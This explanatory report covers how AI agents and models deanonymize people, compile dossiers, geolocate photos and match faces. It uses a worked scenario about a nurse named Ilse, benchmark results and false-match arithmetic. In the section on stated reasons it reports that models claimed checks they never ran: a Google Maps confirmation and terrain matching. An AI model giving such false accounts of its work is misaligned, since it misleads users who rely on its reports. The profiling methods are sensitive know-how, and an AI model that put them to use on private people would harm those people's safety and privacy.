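# How Well AI Can Identify People, Places and Culprits from Public Information

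## What it means to identify a person, a place or a culprit from public information

Open-source investigation means finding things out from material that anyone can obtain, such as posts, photos, maps and public records. Practitioners often call it OSINT, for open-source intelligence, and it is unrelated to open-source software. Journalists use it to check where a video comes from, police and intelligence services use it to find people, and human-rights lawyers use it to document crimes in countries they are not allowed to enter. For most of its history it was slow work for specialists. AI systems can now do a good part of it, including some of the work of identifying strangers by name.

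### Six tasks

Suppose a woman named Ilse posts on a rowing forum under a made-up handle. She complains about night shifts, mentions that she gets her cat's insulin at staff price, and once posted a photo of the river from her kitchen window. Her page on a professional network, under her real name, lists a veterinary nursing diploma and two animal hospitals, and a regatta's results page lists her in the women's double sculls. Ilse would not mind a stranger reading any one of these, but a stranger who combined them would learn her name, her workplace, which nights she is away from home and almost exactly where she lives.

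"Putting them together" covers several different tasks, and a system that does one of them well may do another badly.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | In Ilse's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Someone's text or images | A trait the person did not state | The forum posts suggest a veterinary nurse |
| Linking | Two accounts or records | A judgement on whether they belong to the same person | The rowing handle and an old handle on a cat-health board are both hers |
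| Deanonymization | An anonymous or pseudonymous account or record | A real identity | The handle leads to her full name |
| Geolocation | A photo with no location data in the file | A place, anything from a country to a street | The window photo leads to one stretch of riverbank |
| Dossier compilation | A name | A report on that person from many sources | Her name leads to her jobs, races, shifts and address |
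| Attribution | A text, or an incident and its traces | The author, or whoever was responsible | Someone frees the dogs at a breeder's outside the city, and the answer is a claim about who did it |

Attribute inference can succeed without identifying anybody. Inferring that someone is a veterinary nurse, for example, still leaves many candidates. Linking two pseudonyms can also succeed without revealing who is behind them. Deanonymization usually needs some of both. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as profiling an anonymous person from their posts and then matching the profile to a known identity. A dossier works in the opposite direction, starting from the name. Geolocation identifies the place where a photo was taken, which reveals where Ilse lives only if someone knows that she took the photo at home.

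Attributing an incident differs from all of these because it ends in an accusation. Ilse works nights, knows animals and has been rude about the breeder online, which makes her a candidate but does not show that she opened the cages. A system could identify the person behind every account on the forum without establishing who opened them.

### What counts as public

Open source information is usually defined as information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. This definition comes from the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual for investigators of war crimes and human-rights violations, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center. Ilse's forum posts qualify, and so would an answer that a state agency must give to anyone who files a freedom-of-information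 request.

Some sources are harder to classify as open or closed. A site that requires a login is still open if anybody may register. A paid database is open if anybody may pay, and closed if it sells only to police or licensed private investigators. The dark web, the part of the internet that people reach only through special software such as the Tor browser, counts as open as long as nobody breaks into anything. Scraping a site against its terms of service may get the scraper banned even if it isn't illegal in itself. According to OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center, the clearest line is contact with other users. Reading Ilse's posts is open-source work, but messaging her to ask where she works is not. An AI agent that befriends someone under a false name is therefore not doing open-source investigation, even if it never breaks into an account.

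Specialists disagree about hacked and leaked material. The Berkeley manual treats it as technically open once it is online, but warns that law and ethics may restrict its use. An earlier definition, which Koenig and a co-author based on the same manual before its release, excluded anything obtained illegally. Freeman (2021), in *Hacked and Leaked*, separates hacked information, which an outsider takes without authorisation, from leaked information, which an insider may see but may not share. In Freeman's view, both fit the definition of open source, but material that nobody meant to publish is different in kind. The disagreement matters for reading test results because an agent that can search stolen customer databases has a much easier job than one limited to the ordinary web. A success rate therefore means little without a list of the sources used.

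ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), which binds the US intelligence agencies, counts information as publicly available if the public can get it by subscription or purchase. But it does not treat all such information as harmless. An agency normally needs approval from its head or a senior delegate before it buys datasets with a substantial volume of Americans' personal details.

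### Why a few facts are enough

A few ordinary facts can identify a person without a name, because each one rules out everyone who does not share it. Suppose Ilse's city has 400,000 inhabitants (all the numbers here are made up). Half are women, which leaves 200,000. If 15% of those are in their thirties, 30,000 remain. If one in 500 of those works as a veterinary nurse, 60 remain, and if one in 300 people rows in regattas, the expected number falls to 0.2. Since Ilse fits all four facts, she is probably the only person in the city who does.

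The multiplication assumes that the facts are independent, and often they are not. If the animal hospital has a staff rowing crew, the last step removes far fewer people than calculated. Cook gives the same warning about a simpler version of the calculation in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*. One bit of information halves a population. Zip code, sex and full date of birth together carry about 29.7 bits, and singling out one American takes between 28 and 29.

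Sweeney had already checked this against real populations. The starting point of Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, was the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which cost twenty dollars and came on two diskettes. It gave each voter's name, address, zip code, birth date and sex. Many US states were meanwhile distributing hospital records that contained diagnoses, zip codes, birth dates and sex, but no names. Anyone who held both could match them on the columns they shared. A match is only useful if few people have the same combination, and in Cambridge there were far more combinations than voters:

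2 sexes × 5 zip codes × 365 days × 100 years = 365,000 combinations, for 54,805 voters.

If the voters were spread evenly, about 86% of them would have a unique combination. Real voters cluster in some ages and neighbourhoods, so the true share would be lower.

Sweeney used 1990 census counts and found that zip code, birth date and sex likely made 87% of the US population unique, or 216 million of 248 million people. The figure fell to 53% with town instead of zip code, and to 18% with county. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, by Golle, repeated the analysis with the 2000 census and found 63%, which people quote much less often than Sweeney's famous 87%.

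Movements single people out even more easily. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone records from one and a half million people. The records gave each person's position only by the hour and to the nearest antenna. Four such points, say the antennas near Ilse's home, hospital, boathouse and supermarket at four known hours, were enough to single out 95% of the people in the data. Making the records coarser protects people surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so by that formula data ten times coarser would still leave about four fifths of the original uniqueness.

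The 95% figure is specific to that dataset. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* puts the share at nearly 75% for four points in phone records from Shenzhen, and adding more points barely raised that share. A larger population doesn't offer much protection either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* gives a lower bound of 22% for the risk, compared with the 5% that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

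All these figures measure uniqueness, but a unique record still has no name attached. Identifying the person requires a second source that contains both the same facts and the name. Sweeney used the voter list, and two other researchers later matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. When no such source was readily available, a person had to search for the information, and AI has changed that part of the work most.

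### The systems that do the looking

A language model is an AI system trained on text that reads and writes language. Given Ilse's posts, it can write out what they imply about her. A vision-language model also takes images, so it can analyze the window photo. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as web search. It looks something up, reads the result, chooses what to look up next, and continues until it has an answer or stops without one. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and treats agents as a separate category. Older software could speed up single stages, such as copying web pages or picking names out of text, while an agent can run the stages together.

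*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) describes agents that try to link a unique record of someone's movements to a name by searching and reading public web pages. An attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24.

### Scoring the answers

An agent that always names somebody will sometimes be right, so the number of correct answers alone is a poor measure of its ability. Suppose an agent gets ten pseudonymous accounts from the rowing forum and a list of 500 club members, called the candidate pool, and has to say which member is behind each account. Eight of the ten account holders are on the list, so the base rate is 80%. The agent names a member for five of the accounts. It abstains on the other five, naming nobody, because it finds the evidence too weak. Four of its five names are correct.

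Suppose an agent is given ten accounts, eight of which belong to people who can be identified, and it names five people, four of them correctly. Its precision, the share of the names given that are correct, is four out of five, or 80%. Its recall, the share of identifiable people it correctly identified, is four out of eight, or 50%. A bolder agent might name someone for all ten accounts and get six right. Its recall would be higher, at 75%, but its precision would be only 60%, with four people wrongly named instead of one. An advertiser might prefer the bolder agent, but someone looking for the culprit in a crime should prefer the more cautious one.

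The task's difficulty depends on the size of the candidate pool and the base rate. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates but only once in 500 tries with 500. If the base rate were lower and only two of the ten account holders had been on the list, an agent that still named five people would be wrong about at least three of them, so its precision could not exceed 40%. Lermen and colleagues run most of their tests at a base rate of 100%, which they say is the best case for the attacker. Someone trying to identify the owner of a real anonymous account rarely knows whether that person is on the list.

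### New ability or lower cost

Although Sweeney's voter list cost only twenty dollars, most people's medical records stayed private in practice, because someone would have had to match them to the list and hardly anyone was worth the effort. Practical obscurity, a term from US law, is the protection that public facts have because finding and combining them takes effort.

AI could make identification easier by finding things that no investigator could, or by finding what any good investigator could at a small fraction of the cost. Most of the evidence so far supports the second possibility. Lermen and colleagues say that their models rely on the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the cost has fallen. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), agents and professional investigators answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers,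 and the agents matched the professionals at one eighteenth of the cost. Some of the agents' methods went beyond web search, such as working out a time zone from the timestamps on someone's published code, but a technically minded investigator knows that method too.

*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) is the best evidence here that AI can get better results than human experts, as well as cheaper ones. Its agent found more facts about people than the experts, who found 15.40 on average, and a version running on GPT-4o, by now an old model, needed only about five minutes. It is less clear whether this is a new ability, because an expert with another day might have caught up. To show a new ability, a study would have to give skilled investigators all the time they wanted and find that they still failed where the model succeeded.

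The distinction between a lower price and a new ability is fairly clear for one target, but it blurs when the targets are a whole population. At $2.24 and 17 minutes each, a million attempts would cost $2.24 million and take about 32 years one after another, or twelve days with a thousand agents working at once. No agency could have hired enough people to do that by hand, so at this scale a low enough price amounts to a new ability. This estimate holds only if the millionth attempt goes as smoothly as the first. The public directories that the agents search have defences against automated visitors, and *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* tested too few cases to encounter them to any great extent.

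## Working out where a photo was taken

The photo from Ilse's kitchen window has no coordinates in the file, so anyone trying to locate it has to work from what it shows, such as the river and the far bank. Researchers have used software to try to locate such photos since 2008. The first methods looked for similar pictures, later ones sorted photos into regions, and recent ones reason from visible clues and check the result on maps. The newer methods still use parts of the older ones.

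### Similar photos and cells on a map

The simplest method is to find a similar photo whose location is known. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) traces the worldwide version of this method to IM2GPS, a 2008 system that compared a new photo with a collection of geotagged photos (ones with coordinates attached) and assigned it the location of the closest match. This works well if the collection includes a photo of the same place. But no collection covers the whole planet, so many later researchers restricted themselves to single cities, such as Orlando or San Francisco, or to beaches or mountain ranges.

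In 2016, Google's PlaNet divided the globe into cells and used a neural network to pick the cell where a photo was most likely taken. Smaller cells allow more precise answers, but the network then has more cells to tell apart and fewer training photos from each.

PIGEON is a Stanford system for playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and drop a pin on a world map where they think it is. Haas and colleagues trained it on 400,000 images from 100,000 game locations. They drew its 2,203 cells along administrative borders, since road markings and signs often change at a border, then merged districts with few photos and split crowded ones. In training they also gave partial credit for nearby cells:

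credit = exp(−(d_cell − d_right) / 75)

Here d_right is the distance in kilometres from the photo to the centre of the correct cell, and d_cell is the distance to the centre of the cell under consideration. If d_right is 20 km, a neighbouring cell centred 60 km away gets exp(−40/75), or 0.59, while a cell centred 500 km away gets about 0.002. Earlier systems did not take into account which cells were next to each other.

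After choosing the five most likely cells, PIGEON compares the photo with clusters of training photos inside them and takes the location of the best match. This step raised the share of guesses within 1 km from 1.3% to 4.8%. On 5,000 Street View locations held back from training, the finished system got the country right 92% of the time, with a median error of 44 km, but only 5.4% of its guesses fell within 1 km. A headline that reports a single accuracy figure can therefore mislead, because a system that is very good at identifying countries may rarely find the right street.

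### Reasoning from clues

PIGEON outputs only coordinates. A vision-language model can also read a shop sign, recognise a type of tree and write down what each suggests, much as good GeoGuessr players do. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, placed a photo of a road. A house in the distance had white walls and a red hipped roof, which suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which suggested northern Portugal or Galicia, the north-western corner of Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, as they commonly are in Spain but not in Portugal, so he settled on Galicia.

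This applies to places the same process of elimination that singled out Ilse from her job and her sport. It requires many minor facts about things like signposts, and large models have learned many such facts. They have also learned about obscure places, which is sometimes enough to identify the location. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives the example of a pub called the Stag's Head, which Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. Two weaker models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, were misled by a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, and Opus, after some confusion, answered Melbourne.

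### Checking the guess

Casapu's answer was a region of roughly 30,000 square kilometres. Narrowing that to one road takes maps, which agents can consult. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GeoPAVE, which first has a model list up to three candidate locations, each with coordinates, a confidence score, reasons, and tags for uncertainties such as conflicting clues. The tags determine which checks follow. The agent may examine the language on signs, search the web for the scene, or compare a candidate with data on elevation, water and nearby businesses. Each result supports, refutes or refines a candidate, and a severe contradiction eliminates it. The model then re-examines the photo alongside the evidence, and the highest-scoring remaining candidate becomes the answer.

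This is how the process might work for Casapu's photo (the details from here on are invented). The first pass suggests Galicia, northern Portugal and Asturias, which is further east along the Spanish coast. A search on signposts lowers the score for Portugal. The photo shows a ridge to the left of the road with a strip of sea behind it, and elevation data rule out such a view at the Asturian spot. The text on a half-legible board near the house ends in "-eiro", and a map search finds four Galician guesthouses that would fit. Street View shows the wrong kind of wall at three of them. At the fourth, the roof, wall and signposts all match the photo, so the agent reports that bend in the road as the location.

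People also use geometry for this last step. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces notes by an expert who found that the angles of the ridge and the road in a mountain scene in Argentina fitted Provincial Route 1 in San Luis.

In tests, checking helped less than this story suggests, at least at street level. Jiang and colleagues tested GeoPAVE on 2,524 photos of places where people had checked in on the app Foursquare. Its underlying model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, placed 14.9% of them within 500 metres on its own and 16.9% with the checks. The share within 750 km rose from 78.8% to 85.9%, so checking mostly corrected guesses that were in the wrong part of the world. On another photo set, MAPBench-V2, the share within 25 km rose from 45% to 63%. On the older IM2GPS3K set, it rose by only one percentage point, and GPT-5.5 did better there without a checking system.

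Searching can also make a wrong guess worse. In a test described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, the chatbot Grok was given a photo of the floods in Valencia. It concluded from the other clues that the photo was taken in Europe, then settled on Venice. Later steps often built on an early error, so a model that got the place wrong tended to get the date and photographer wrong too. This is the reason to make an agent keep several candidate locations and try to refute them.

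### Scoring a guess

GeoGuessr does not publish its scoring rule, but Haas and colleagues worked it out by recording results from the game. On the world map it is approximately

score = 5000 × exp(−d / 1492.7)

where d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true location.

| Distance from the true spot | GeoGuessr score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 200 km | 4,373 |
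| 2,000 km | 1,309 |

On the game's 5,000-point scale, a guess 500 metres off scores only 15 points more than one 5 km off, though the first could put an investigator on the right street and the second could be in another town. Even a guess 200 km off keeps 87% of the points. This scoring suits a game about telling Galicia from Portugal, but it is a poor measure of how well someone could find a particular home.

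Bellingcat, an investigative group that specialises in open-source reporting, therefore added a second measure, which Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, call the Mean Log Score. It runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, so cutting the distance error to a tenth always adds the same amount to the score. Going from 2,000 km to 200 km counts as much as going from 5 km to 500 metres, whereas in GeoGuessr the first improvement adds 3,064 points and the second adds 15.

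Average scores can also mislead. Suppose a model places nine of ten photos exactly and puts the tenth on the other side of the planet, scoring no points for it. Its average score is 4,500, which the formula converts to a distance of 157 km, although none of its guesses was close to 157 km off. Its median error is zero. So two tests can rank the same models differently because one reports an average score and the other a median distance.

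### Bellingcat's three rounds

In June 2025 Bellingcat asked 20 AI models to locate 25 of its own holiday photos, taken on every continent, and compared the results with those of Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. Some photos showed signs or buildings, and others showed little but landscape. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, but Lens beat most of the models. The map blog The Map Room pointed out in *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) that the few ChatGPT models that beat Lens did so only narrowly.

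Bellingcat repeated the test in August with 24 models. It dropped five photos because it had published them in the first article, and it scored answers from 0 to 10 for being correct and specific. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a repost of Bellingcat's article by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that Google's AI Mode now led. OpenAI's new GPT-5, even in its more expensive versions, was considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the OpenAI model that had won two months earlier. One photo showed a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most older models had got the country right but chosen Scheveningen, a Dutch resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro chose France, and only AI Mode identified Noordwijk. OpenAI had meanwhile withdrawn o4-mini-high, so for a time its customers had a worse geolocation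 tool than before.

The October 2026 round was harder. Postma and Ramalho used 52 photos that had never been published online and asked for a single pair of coordinates for each. They tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, along with GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and GeoCLIP, an older specialised system that does not generate text. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked highest. The best models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km of their true locations, and several placed at least 10 of the 52 within 1 km.

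Some tools gave no answer for certain photos. GeoSeer's fast version rejected four photos as unsuitable, a Mistral model rejected one, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 once failed to give coordinates, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on one photo.

Postma and Ramalho conclude that models have improved considerably since 2025. The size of the improvement can't be measured from their results because both the photos and the scoring changed, but the models' strong performance on harder photos suggests a real advance.

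### Near-superhuman, or far from perfect

Bellingcat ran its October round in reply to Anthropic, which had written in September that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Anthropic had taken 6,000 geotagged photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, balanced them across continents and removed those that no one could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no access to search or other tools. As a human baseline, Anthropic used the GeoGuessr results that Haas and colleagues had collected over 458 matches.

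| Model or group of players | Median error | Share within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01%) | 151 km | – |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | – |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | – |

Postma and Ramalho answered that no model was close to perfect at finding the exact spot. They added that Anthropic's post was about military targeting, where a wrong location can kill people.

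The two sets of results agree fairly well. Bellingcat's ten photos out of 52 is 19%, close to the roughly 23% that Anthropic's best models placed within 1 km. Anthropic's best median error was 37 km, and Bellingcat's best models had a median below 25 km. The dispute is about what to compare these numbers with. Anthropic compared median errors, which put Mythos Preview far ahead of the champions. Bellingcat judged the models against the needs of its own work, and a model that places three quarters of its photos more than a kilometre away doesn't meet them. The choice of metric also affects comparisons between models. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have the same median error, but K3 lands within 1 km nearly twice as often.

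The comparison with human players is the weakest part of Anthropic's claim. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no human results for the Flickr photos. The players instead saw Street View scenes, in rounds that get harder as a match goes on, and could have as little as 15 seconds left to answer once their opponent guessed. But they also had an advantage, because they could turn and move around in the scene, while the models got one still frame.

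In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison. They let 23 models, none of them Mythos models, look around and move through Street View in 42 rounds taken from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cups. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to missing by 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round beat it, averaging 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km. The comparison is still uneven, since the finalists had one minute and a map to click on, the agents had 40 steps and no map, and picking the better of two human guesses favors the humans. Nearly 46% of the agents' attempts at these rounds scored zero, mostly because the agent used up its steps or declined to guess, although any guess would have scored something. On a separate set of 80 locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall and 4,324 on those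 it answered.

The choice of photos affects accuracy at least as much. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 placed 57% of the IM2GPS3K photos within 25 km of where they were taken, but only 39% of the Foursquare photos and 35% of MAPBench-V2. GeoVista, a small open model, named the right city for 73% of the images in its developers' own test set, according to The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity*. When Jiang and colleagues tested it on the Foursquare photos, it placed 39% within 25 km. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers 25 models and four photo sets, reports 61% accuracy on pictures similar to social media posts and poor results on ordinary street views.

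One reason is that people keep photographing the same places. Haas and colleagues found that in four older test sets, between 58% and 77% of the photos were taken within 100 metres of a photo in the collection that researchers commonly used for training. In a newer set of only Street View images, the figure was 8%. A version of their system trained on Flickr and Wikipedia photos placed 37% of the photos in the older IM2GPS3K set within 25 km of their true location, but 9% of those in the newer set. Anthropic's photos also come from Flickr. Anthropic got similar results on photos newer than its models' training data, so the models had not simply memorised the pictures, but they could still have seen other photos of the same popular places.

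The best models can fairly be called "approaching superhuman" at finding the general area of a travel photo, compared with a fast player under time pressure. Neither test shows that they are this good at finding exact spots, or compared with an investigator who has an afternoon to work on the photo.

### Ten photos from colleagues' phones

*AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), tested the same claim on a smaller scale in November. The site's fact-checkers used ten photos from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, with the location data removed. They tried the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini (running Gemini 3) and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, as well as DeepSeek, GeoSeer and the open-source geolocation tool Geo-Sleuth.

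The median error was 390 metres for ChatGPT, 630 metres for Geo-Sleuth, 259 km for Gemini and 420 km for DeepSeek. But GeoSeer had the highest total GeoGuessr score, followed by Doubao. They were somewhat less exact on most photos but made fewer very large errors, which lower the average score. The Paper warns that ten photos and a single run prove little, and the change in the top two between measures supports that. GeoSeer's website advertises 67% within 1 km on IM2GPS3K, which deserves some suspicion because GPT-5.5 got 35% within 2 km on the same set in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

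Geo-Sleuth, a current tool, combines many of the older methods. It extracts text and any remaining metadata, runs a reverse image search and lists candidate locations. It then analyses the sun's direction, shadows, terrain and skyline, and separately matches the photo against satellite and street-level images. A language model examines only the few highest-ranked candidates, and the final report gives coordinates, an error radius and a confidence rating. The error radius is useful because coordinates alone look equally exact whether the tool has found the street or is guessing at the country.

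People are evidently not good at guessing which of their own photos a model can locate. Before the test, the fact-checkers ranked the photos by how hard they looked to locate. A Los Angeles street with a legible bus stop and a well-known building seemed easiest, but it came seventh in the tools' combined scores because Gemini placed it in Japan. The tools did best on a photo from Spain that the fact-checkers had ranked in the middle. All six tools came within a kilometre of the true location, and their combined score implies an average error of about 140 metres.

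Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model abilities, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the two models were roughly tied at the top of its index. None of the tests above included either model. They may well do better, but GPT-5's results are a reason not to assume that a newer model is better at this task.

### Whether the stated reasons hold up

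An investigator who gets a location from a model will want to know why the model chose it. Talreja and colleagues tested the explanations models give. Casapu and two other GeoGuessr experts, all co-authors, wrote 800 explanations for 500 Street View scenes, listing the clues they used and where in the world each clue occurs. Models then explained their guesses for the same scenes.

To compare the two, a language model scored each statement in a model's explanation from 0 to 100 for how far the expert's evidence supported it, and each of the expert's clues for how well the explanation covered it. The F1 score combines the two averages. Experts scored 57 against each other, since two people rarely pick the same clues. GPT-4.1, the best model, scored 44. A language model that was given the location but not the photo scored 18 by making up plausible clues. Some small open models scored only 22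 to 25, hardly better than the model without the photo, although they named the right country for around 60% of the scenes.

Even among the large models, accuracy and the quality of explanations aren't closely related. Gemini 3 Pro identified 90% of countries correctly and scored 40 for its explanations, while GPT-4.1 identified 78% correctly. Two of the three experts were correct about 97% of the time and the third 90%, although they occasionally had a compass, which the models lacked.

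The automatic scorer differed from human graders by about 12 points on a typical explanation, nearly as much as the gap between models and experts. These errors largely cancel out over hundreds of explanations, so the gap is probably real. But the score measures agreement with an expert, so a model would lose points for using a valid clue the expert had ignored.

The individual mistakes are more damning. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech road in Germany because of a roadside post it took to be uniquely German. It identified a factory in an Indian landscape as a particular sugar plant in Egypt. For a scene in Ukraine, it named the right country but then wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact spot, though it had no access to maps. The Paper reports a similar case, in which ChatGPT said afterwards that it had never carried out the three-dimensional terrain matching it had described.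 Talreja and colleagues think that models often jump to a conclusion and then write reasons to fit. The models also overlook small details. They missed the striped ends of a bridge that experts used to place one scene in Panama, and the distant snow poles and barely visible dashed line that experts used to place another in Norway.

A model's explanation is therefore a useful list of things to check, but it is not evidence that anyone has checked them. A log of the searches an agent ran is better evidence because the software records each search as it happens.

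### City, countryside and the rest of the world

City photos are much easier to locate than countryside photos. When Haas and colleagues divided their Street View locations into fifths by population density, PIGEON's median error was under 10 km in the densest fifth, compared with 44 km overall. City scenes contain more signs, shopfronts and distinctive buildings. PIGEON's predictions were least certain for tunnels, forests, open water, dark scenes, interiors and football stadiums.

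Accuracy also varies by region. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), a test of ten models, reports better results in North America and Western Europe than in regions that are scarce in the data, and finds that city settings and landmarks account for much of the success. Tests based on Street View provide little evidence about mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, where Google has little or no imagery. An agent that confirms its guesses against Street View has the same limitation, which is presumably why Geo-Sleuth also uses panoramas from the Chinese company Baidu.

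The photo that The Paper's fact-checkers rated hardest showed a road near Lake Turkana in Kenya, with almost nothing on it to search for. The view from Ilse's window, which shows a city river and a built-up bank opposite, is near the easy end of the scale.

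## Identifying the person in a photo

Suppose a stranger has a photo of Ilse rowing in the double sculls and wants to know her name. A face-matching system could compare her face with a database of photos and find the headshot on her professional page. A general-purpose AI model might recognise a president, whose face appeared often in its training data, but not a veterinary nurse. Anyone can also find her name without using her face, by looking up her boat's race number on the regatta's results page, which lists the crew.

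News stories often treat these methods as one ability, although they fail in different ways. A model that refuses to recognise faces may still read a race number, and a badge, uniform or caption can reveal a name just as easily. Using such context is a standard part of open-source investigation.

### From a face to a ranked list

NIST, the US standards institute, runs the main public tests of face-matching software. A talk by one of its scientists, Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, sets out how a search works:

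1. The software finds the face in the photo and aligns it.
2. A neural network converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Two photos of the same person should produce similar templates.
3. The software compares the new template with the stored template of every photo in the database. Each comparison gives a similarity score.
4. The software ranks the results by score. It then returns either everything above a threshold or a fixed number of candidates.

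In one of Grother's examples, the best candidate scores 3.142, the next 2.998, and the eighth 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns one candidate. With no threshold, it returns all eight and leaves the choice to a human reviewer. Police investigations commonly work in the second way, so the system always ranks some photo first, even if the person isn't in the database, in which case every candidate is wrong.

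Modern software is extremely good at identifying people who are in its database. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among photos of 12 million other people, and current algorithms ranked it first even when they searched with a photo of him in full profile. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in NIST's 2024 results, software from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of people at a setting where one search in 1,000 produced a false match.

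How far to trust a match also depends on how many of the people being searched for are in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches with software that performs this well on their photos. If 500 of the people they are looking for are in the database, the software finds about 499 of them and produces 0.5 false matches on average, so about one match in 1,000 is wrong. If only ten are in the database, it finds all ten and produces about one false match, so about one match in eleven is wrong.

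### One in a million, a billion times

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. One in a million sounds safe, and for unlocking a phone it mostly is, because the phone makes one comparison. A search makes as many comparisons as there are photos in the database. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

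P = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

where FMR is the false match rate and N is the number of photos. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against 500 known cheats. At one in a million, an innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching one of them, so 10,000 visitors produce about five false alarms a day.

With a billion faces, the same setting is hopeless:

expected false candidates = 1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000 per search

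The chance of at least one false match is then practically 100%. To limit false candidates to one per thousand searches, the operator would need a false match rate of one in a trillion. Raising the threshold achieves that, but the system then misses more true matches.

The formula is useful as a warning, but it doesn't reliably predict false matches. Grother points out that some algorithms keep the chance of a false match roughly constant as the database grows. If the database contains a true match, it will also usually rank above the false ones. But the thousand strangers are the people in the database who look most like the person in the photo, so a witness who agrees that the top candidate resembles the culprit adds very little evidence.

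The false match rate also differs greatly between demographic groups. Grother gives results for one 2023 algorithm at a threshold meant to produce 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 and under, and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that developers can reduce these gaps. Very small images, such as a distant face of 32 by 24 pixels, also produce high similarity scores between strangers.

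### What general-purpose models do

Before releasing image input for GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI tested whether the model would name people in photos. The test photos showed celebrities, members of Congress and, as stand-ins for private people, company employees. The *GPTV System Card* reports that OpenAI could make the model refuse to identify people more than 98% of the time. This figure measures the model's willingness to identify people rather than its ability. The Decoder reported that year that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people, such as OpenAI's chief executive, but not people with few photos online.

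Refusing has drawbacks. Blind testers of Be My Eyes, an app that describes a user's surroundings, told OpenAI that they wanted to know what the people they met looked like, as sighted people do. OpenAI called its refusals "fairly broad but imperfect", and some were too broad. A developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that GPT-4o refused any picture that showed part of a person, even when the task had nothing to do with who the person was.

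Companies' written rules stayed strict, but their models varied in how often they refused. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to build facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and Anthropic has told customers in its developer documentation that Claude refuses to name people in images. *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of whether models will piece together private information about individuals, found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused at consistently high rates, especially when asked to re-identify someone. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at intermediate rates, and most open models refused only occasionally. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

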